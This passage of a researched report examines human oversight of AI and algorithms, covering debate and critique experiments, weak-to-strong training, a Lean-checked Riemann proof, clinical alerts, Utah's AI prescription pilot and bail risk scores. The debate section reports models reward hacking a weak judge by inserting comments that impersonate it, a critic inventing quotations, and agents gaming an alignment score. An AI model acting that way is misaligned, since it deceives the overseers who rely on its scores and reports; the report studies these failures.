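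Reminders may also lose their effect once doctors have seen hundreds of them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes as people keep using a tool. Doctors could likewise learn to ignore the traffic lights, or to obey them without thinking.

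### Telling overseers that the AI discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI in hiring and lending (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some worked without AI, some used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some used a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

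The professionals followed both AIs equally often, so the warning did not make them more sceptical of the discriminatory one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

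Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They often overrode the AI, partly to suit their own preferences, and earned no more than the group without AI. Most would have earned more by always following either system. A high override rate therefore does not prove that oversight is good.

The experiment also gave participants a reason to accept discrimination. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicants performed or how much they repaid, and the generic AI predicted these outcomes more accurately than the fair one, so rejecting its advice for the sake of fairness could cost them money. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions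 had been correct. A warning about discrimination may therefore achieve little unless the employer also wants staff to act on it.

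## Experiments on judging work beyond the judge's own ability

The doctors and recruiters in those trials could do the task themselves, even if the software did it better. A trial judge who hears a DNA result usually cannot do the analysis, and so is in the position of Goldman's novice, who has to choose between experts without being one. AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people can supervise systems that are better at the task than they are. They have tested debates between AI systems, AI-written critiques, and ways of training a strong model under a weak supervisor. Mathematicians have a more reliable method, machine-checked proof, but it works only for questions that can be stated exactly.

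### Why checking can be easier than producing

Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years because it has to search through many possibilities. Checking a proposed answer takes only an instant, since the checker just multiplies the factors together.

Faults can also be easier to confirm than to find. A reviewer who is told that pages 4 and 90 of a report contradict each other needs to read only those two pages to check, but would have to read the whole report to confirm that it contains no contradictions.

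*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared how well AI models solve programming and logic problems with how well they check answers to them. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems could tell right answers from wrong ones 76% to 91% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the advantage of checking, because a guess about whether an answer is correct is right about half the time, while a guess at the solution to an open problem is almost never right.

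Checking work is not always easier than doing it. A doctor may be able to check a diagnosis only by making it again from the same findings.

### A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that the release consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code, with no paper. Reading the code at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

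The code was in Lean, a language in which every step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step. The check doesn't depend on understanding why the proof works, so the kernel can check an argument that no person has followed.

The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

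1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
4. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Only the first of these requires expertise in number theory. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before, so nobody could have tailored it to fit the proof.

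*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports separate checks that also found no errors, including checks of a later version with only 76,000 lines. Rubinstein also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers. The guide's 22 November version still did not prove thirteen hypotheses on which the main inequality depended, so readers had to rely on the Lean code for those. Mathematicians could therefore be confident that the theorem was true before they could follow the whole argument, by trusting the checkers rather than deferring to Claude.

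That trust needed strengthening in 2026. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents had become very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes building a new checker, con-leche, with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and the compiler that turns the checker into a working program could still contain a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, since the two languages' compilers are unlikely to share the same bug.

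No proof checker can verify that a formal statement expresses the claim people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This fails in Lean because its natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

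The kernel would catch a false statement, because it has no proof, but not a true statement that is weaker than the intended one. OpenAI released 290 mathematics results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

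Reading a theorem's statement can itself take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When Xena published the post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

Similarly, a computer at a benefits agency could prove that a program applies a coded rule correctly to every possible claim, but lawyers would still have to confirm that the coded rule matches the statute.

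### Debate before a weaker judge

Few expert opinions can be put in a form that a proof-checking kernel can verify. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, relies on an opponent to find the faults instead. Two AI systems, often copies of the same model, receive opposite answers to a question. Each argues for its answer and responds to the other over several rounds, and a less capable judge then picks a winner. The hope is that when the two systems are equally capable, defending a lie is harder than exposing it.

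Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. Consultancy resembles a trial in which only the prosecution has an expert.

Early results were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When the judge had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This last result is discouraging for courts, where the difficulty is often that the judge has the expert's data but cannot interpret it.

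Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 507 people recruited online. Participants answered questions on ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, each with one true and one false answer. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of up to 100 words. Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking to a single AI adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

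This is the best recent evidence that debate helps people, but the benefit is modest. Random guessing would be right half the time, and the debate group started with lower accuracy than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. Combining several participants' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting participants discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

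Debate was less dependable when the judge was also an AI. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. A court or agency could not safely save money by having a cheap model judge the debates.

#### Persuasive but wrong

Debate fails if judges reward style over substance. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. In most debates, the researchers altered one side's arguments by adding jargon, logical fallacies, length or repeated appeals to information introduced early. These changes shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether or not it was right. Only 30% of participants could identify the altered side.

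The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only alterations that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But this gap may reflect some stories being harder than others, because there were only four stories and the speaking order was fixed within each one.

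Focusing on physical evidence may help judges reach the right verdict. Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Nobody has yet shown that telling judges to do this would make them more accurate.

The risk grows when developers train a system to win a judge's approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and the judge's approval kept rising while the answers got worse. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of the answers contained these comments.

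Adding a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solver's answer, kept the judge accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the solver according to the true answers. More importantly, its accuracy did not collapse afterwards. But the critic learned to exploit the judge. Until the researchers limited its word count, it won almost every debate by writing at length. With an even weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solver's answer.

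A software company that revises its reports until an agency's staff find them convincing could create similar pressure without meaning to deceive anyone.

### Critiques that help a reviewer find faults

A critique is simpler than a debate. One system produces an answer, a second looks for faults in it, and the reviewer checks the reported faults and decides. The critic may agree with the answer. Elasky and colleagues review experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise.

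Elasky and colleagues tested whether critiques help a weaker AI model judge a stronger one's answers to programming and logic problems. In three of the five pairs of models tested, showing the judge a critique raised its score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In the other two pairs, it made no difference. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing, so an institution may not need a full debate.

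In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, neither was true. One of those judges worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, because it tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to show whether the critic's skill or the judge's checking matters more. The judges who benefited ended up about as accurate as the critic, so they probably gained from its skill without adding much of their own.

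Critiques help a less expert reviewer most when they point to something the reviewer can see. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of published papers. One expert considered an AI-written objection among the most damaging of all. It pointed out an inconsistency within the reviewed paper, which a reader could confirm without outside knowledge.

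Omissions are harder to detect. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and Litvak had created the seven they all missed by deleting information. Using several systems therefore helps when they miss different kinds of errors, but not when they all miss the same kind. Every reviewer could likewise miss a failed test that was left out of a laboratory report.

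Litvak did not count false alarms, and these could make a long combined list useless to someone who cannot judge which items matter. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes this problem at a large AI conference. In 5,834 survey responses, participants preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but complained that the AI reviews were too long and did not separate serious issues from minor ones well.

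### Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Another approach accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes and asks whether a strong model can learn the task anyway. Researchers first train a small model on correct answers, so that it does the task imperfectly. The small model then labels new examples, getting some wrong, and the researchers train a larger model on those labels. Finally, they compare the larger model with a copy trained on correct answers:

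performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct answers − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 80%, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered two-thirds of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that students can outperform their supervisors. *DC-W2S* (2026) attributes this to the stronger student model's better internal representations, meaning that the model already contains a lot of knowledge about the subject and even flawed labels can be enough to identify the task.

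Later results vary widely by task. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), an established method recovered 61% of the gap on one set of questions and 27% on another. On a third it scored −11%, meaning the student did worse than its supervisor. Using the weak labels more selectively raised these figures to 65%, 35% and 15%.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a much larger improvement. Two researchers spent seven days refining existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. AI agents then worked on the problem for another five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. But the gain disappeared in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Anthropic also found that the agents had sometimes gamed the score in unexpected ways. The agents could measure their progress only because the researchers had the correct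 answers.

The supervisor's mistakes do the most damage when they follow a pattern. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that if the strong model's knowledge and the weak labels are both biased, combining them will not generally recover the truth. An agency that trains software on its staff's past decisions is a weak supervisor. The software might learn to avoid the staff's occasional mistakes, but if the staff have consistently treated one group more harshly, it will probably learn to do the same.

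### Checkable, scorable or neither

These methods can help an institution only if it can tell whether they work, which depends on the question being asked. A question is checkable if someone can verify the answer when it is given, using fixed rules and without the skill needed to produce it. A question is scorable if later events show whether the answer was right, but many important questions are neither checkable nor scorable.

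| Question | Type | How to test a system's answers |
|---|---|---|
| How much benefit does the rule give someone with this income? | Checkable | Recalculate the amount |
| Did the program carry out its stated formula correctly? | Checkable | Run an independent program |
| Does this patient have pneumonia? | Scorable | Compare with later tests and the course of the illness |
| Will this defendant reoffend if released? | Scorable | Compare forecasts with the later records of those released |
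| What sentence would be just? | Neither | No test; people can only examine the reasons |
| How much risk to a child is acceptable? | Neither | No test; someone with authority has to decide |

A correct calculation can still give a wrong result if the facts are wrong. When a software fault fed zeros into Allegheny County's models, checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the fault. Some legal rules contain words such as "reasonable", which a programmer cannot translate into code without deciding what they require.

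Scoring a forecast takes many cases, because a defendant given a 10% chance of reoffending may reoffend without the forecast being wrong. Some answers can never be known, such as whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released, or whose DNA was on a gun. Judging DNA software therefore requires validation studies.

Questions that are neither checkable nor scorable are the hardest for all of these methods. The earlier experiments on debate and critiques used mathematics, code, factual claims or solved mysteries because measuring success required known correct answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions, so it can show what persuades a judge but not whether the judge was right to be persuaded. Kenton and colleagues warn that weak judges may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from plausible ones when no objective answer exists.

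Many institutional decisions combine questions of fact, forecasts and value judgments. In a bail hearing, a clerk can check whether the software used the right criminal record, and researchers can score its forecasts of reoffending over thousands of cases. But the judge cannot learn from either result how high the risk must be to justify jailing someone who has not been convicted.

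## Records and field trials of AI in clinical use

Doctors often accepted wrong advice from AI in experiments, but in hospitals they reject most prescribing alerts, a common kind of clinical decision support. When a doctor orders a drug, software compares the order with the patient's record and shows a warning if it finds a conflict, such as an allergy or a drug interaction. The doctor can change the order or override the alert.

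### Alerts that doctors override

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Clinical reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Both figures varied with the type of alert.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
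| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Drug or dose risky with poor kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

A high override rate can reflect good judgement at one hospital and dangerous habits at another. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and prescribers accepted 40% of the rest. The researchers then reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate.

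More than half of the overrides were right, so by a simple count even these prescribers did better than if they had obeyed every alert. But the 158 inappropriate overrides exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. The overrides did more harm than good overall if wrongly dismissing a warning does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as wrongly obeying one.

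The number of false alarms helps explain why prescribers habitually override alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that software at a large teaching hospital produced 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts between 2019 and 2021, about 35 a day, and that prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner caused almost half of the alerts. The software searched too long a period for overlapping drugs and did not use patient data, such as heart-rhythm measurements, that would have ruled out some warnings. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

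A doctor who has dismissed dozens of false warnings has good reason to expect the next one to be false, and little reason to read it closely. The rare true warning looks the same as the false ones. Removing the blood-thinner alerts would have halved the interruptions but not solved the whole problem, because prescribers overrode at least 76% of the other alerts, even assuming they overrode every blood-thinner alert.

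Override rates can also exaggerate how often doctors ignore advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). Doctors who did so followed the advice while keeping the drug. But a busy doctor may pick whichever reason closes the window fastest, and the override record alone doesn't show whether the doctor acted on the advice.

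### AI in breast screening

Later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that readers missed in breast screening, a check that most prescribing records lack. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Mammograms with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist, and those with high scores went to two.

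*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The full trial's results are clearer.

| MASAI, full trial | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
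| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced the number of readings by 44% (*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*). Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the woman, so finding more is not a benefit in itself. Interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, are a better test because they include cancers that the readers missed. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the uncertainty range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that interval cancers did not increase much with AI, but not whether they decreased.

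MASAI shows that an institution can safely withdraw some human review if it chooses the cases well and can check the results against later outcomes. The trial compared two ways of organising the work, and neither group relied on AI alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added to the AI's accuracy.

The German study PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, gives more detail about disagreements. It covered 463,094 women, and two radiologists still read each mammogram. The AI labelled some mammograms as clearly normal. It also had a "safety net" for cases where a radiologist recorded a mammogram as unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious. The software then showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

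The safety-net prompt appeared in 3,959 examinations, about 1.5% of those read with AI. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them (27%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, almost one for every five prompts accepted. The second radiologist might have found some of those cancers anyway. Radiologists rejected nearly three-quarters of the prompts, not far below the rejection rates for drug alerts, but these prompts were rare and appeared only after the radiologist had made an independent judgement. Later follow-up is needed to establish how many cancers they missed by rejecting prompts.

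Overall, radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women for further tests. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in ways that statistical adjustment did not remove. The similar result in MASAI, which assigned women to groups at random, reduces this concern.

In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram before they could see the AI's score. If the score passed a set threshold, the case went to a consensus conference even if both radiologists had cleared it. This keeps the first two opinions independent, but loses the labour saving that made MASAI attractive.

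### Detection without AI after months of using it

An overseer who works with AI every day may gradually lose the skill needed to catch its errors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss of skill at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced software that highlights possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy, and doctors then performed some examinations with it and some without.

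The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after. Inexperience does not explain the fall, because each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the software to direct their attention and searched less carefully when it was off. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have found less. The patients may also have differed between the periods, although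 the drop remained after adjustment for factors such as age and sex.

The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had AI, although such software has generally raised detection in randomised trials. Either the doctors' skill fell so far that the software could not make up for it, or the workload or the patients changed as well. A stronger study would introduce the software at randomly chosen centres and keep measuring unaided detection at all of them.

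If the effect is real, it weakens a common argument for a human veto. A hospital might test its doctors before introducing an AI, find that they catch many of its errors, and conclude that supervision works, but that result could be out of date within months.

### Utah's staged withdrawal of review

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system legally take part in renewing prescriptions. It did so through an agreement between Doctronic, which also runs a telehealth service, and a state office that can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI. The agreement makes the dispute over whether AI should provide care without a doctor a practical one.

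A patient proves their identity and photographs their pill bottle or prescription label. The software checks a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician. It cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The software could originally renew 192 drugs, including antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners.

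The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces review by physicians in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

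Press accounts describe the phases differently. Fortune (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases. The contract allows the office to amend the plan in writing, but the state's April 2026 letter still described phase two as review soon after each prescription.

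Physicians lose the power to block renewals at the start of phase two, well before review becomes rare. They can still contact a patient about a bad renewal, but the patient may already have taken the drug. By phase three, physicians will see most renewals only if the software escalates them or the patient or pharmacist asks for review.

#### What the agreement figures measure

In May 2026 the state released results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reports of how often physicians agreed range from 69% to 97%, because the figures answer different questions:

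- 91% is the share of recommended renewals that the first physician considered appropriate. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results.
- 97% is the share that either the first physician or a second one considered appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the disputed cases, so this figure could not be lower than 91%. It implies that the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of them.
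- 69% is the share of escalated cases in which the physician agreed that escalation was right. In the rest, the physician thought the AI had been too cautious.

The first physician agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases when both kinds of decision are counted together. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, explains that another figure, about 80%, comes from a company study of 500 telehealth consultations and concerns diagnosis, not renewals.

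None of these figures measures safety directly. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information that its AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer, the AI and the physician could agree and both be wrong. Agreement would also be high if physicians simply deferred to the AI. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the licensing board, notes that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other, but this is reassuring only if they reached their opinions independently. The state has since started an outside evaluation.

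Phase one also has too few patients to rule out uncommon harms. If 250 patients go through it without a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Doctronic's founders said that tens of thousands of people might use the service in its first year. At that rate, 20,000 patients would suffer about 240 serious injuries. Sampling in phase three could also miss a new fault. If the fault produced 20 bad renewals in a month, a random 5% sample would miss all of them about 36% of the time, and a 10% sample about 12% of the time.

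#### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after it had started, called for its immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April. The board argued that every refill is a clinical decision, because a physician has to check whether the drug still works, whether the dose is still right and whether new risks have appeared. Its chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months, and gave the example of someone on blood thinners who develops an ulcer.

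The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a physician still approved every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. The first point addresses an objection to phase one, but the board was also worried about what would come after it. The American College of Physicians later urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe.

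The board nonetheless had some effect. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted that pharmacy records lack laboratory results, blood pressure trends and diagnoses that a patient may not mention, and that this information matters most for chronic illness, which the pilot treats. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the pilot and adding questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners. It also proposed periodic visits to a physician for patients on several higher-risk drugs.

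The office decided against requiring access to the patient's full medical record. It noted that ordinary renewals often get little individual attention, and that pharmacists in Utah can already dispense some emergency refills without a physician's approval. A strict requirement would also exclude people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of adults in the state. These are fair points against comparing the AI with an ideal physician. The memo's claim that the list already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory tests is less convincing, because the same memo proposed requiring such tests for blood thinners and a diuretic that were still on the list.

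The memo also reported that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the waiver and lifting the limit for renewals. Without those changes, patients could have lost both a physician's review and much of their ability to claim compensation.

In July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The pilot was still in phase one in August, seven months after it began, and physicians were reviewing every renewal. By then the state had formed a joint working group with the board. In October the state announced outside evaluators and more medical AI pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

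About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence yet that patients were better off. Outside testers had found ways a hostile user might exploit the system, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary patients.

### Staff targets and the nH Predict lawsuit

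Utah's plan reduces human review openly and on a schedule. A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth alleges that management similarly reduced human review through performance targets, while people remained formally in charge. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. It based the estimates on records of similar patients.

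In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, the families of two patients who had died alleged that the insurer cut off payment based on these estimates instead of doctors' judgement. They also alleged that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimate, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. For a 20-day estimate, 1% is less than five hours, so staff could not have approved even one extra day if the target applied to each patient. If it applied to the average across patients, staff could have given one patient more time only by giving others less.

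The families allege an error rate of more than 90% because more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. That figure does not measure how often the program was wrong, since few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases. An estimate can also be reasonable for a group of patients even when one patient's need for care differs from it.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the program is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In October 2024 a US Senate subcommittee reported that the company's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase is consistent with the families' account but does not show that nH Predict caused it.

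In February 2025 the judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract-based claims survived, partly because the insurer's documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a court assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a legal claim, so the ruling did not settle whether staff had to follow the algorithm. Evidence of how often staff departed from its estimates, and what happened to them when they did, would help show whether they had to follow it.

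## Judges' use of risk scores in bail and sentencing

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again in the meantime. Many bail courts record the algorithm's recommendation, the judge's decision and what happened to defendants who were released, so they provide unusually good evidence on whether overriding the algorithm helps.

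Most of these tools are simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best known, adds up points for nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal record. It rates the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and adds a yes/no flag for the risk of violent crime. A separate local formula turns these results into a recommendation.

Pretrial risk tools are moderately accurate, which leaves judges many errors to catch. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools whose accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If one defendant will misbehave and another will not, such a tool gives the first a higher score roughly 64% to 73% of the time.

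### The missing outcomes

Researchers cannot directly check whether each override was right, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Released defendants with the same score are a poor comparison group, because the judge may have jailed someone for a reason that didn't apply to them, such as a threat noted in the file.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses differences between judges to estimate how often defendants with a given risk score would misbehave if all of them were released. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Cases went to whichever judge was on shift, so judges working at similar times saw similar defendants. If one judge released everybody with a low score, the misconduct rate among that judge's low-score defendants would be an estimate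 for the whole low-score group.

Few judges release everybody, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for many cut-offs on the risk score to estimate how much misconduct would have followed, at any given release rate, if the algorithm had chosen whom to release.

They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because otherwise a lenient judge might look unskilled merely for accepting more risk.

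### How 62 judges compared with the algorithm

The judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. On average, the defendants they released had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than those the algorithm would have released. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random, though the margin of error is about 28 percentage points.

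These estimates rely on extending a trend beyond most of the data. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge, and made the assumption about the remaining defendants that most favoured the judges, 87% of them still did worse. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the prevention of misconduct, which weakens the objection that they had other aims. The result was similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

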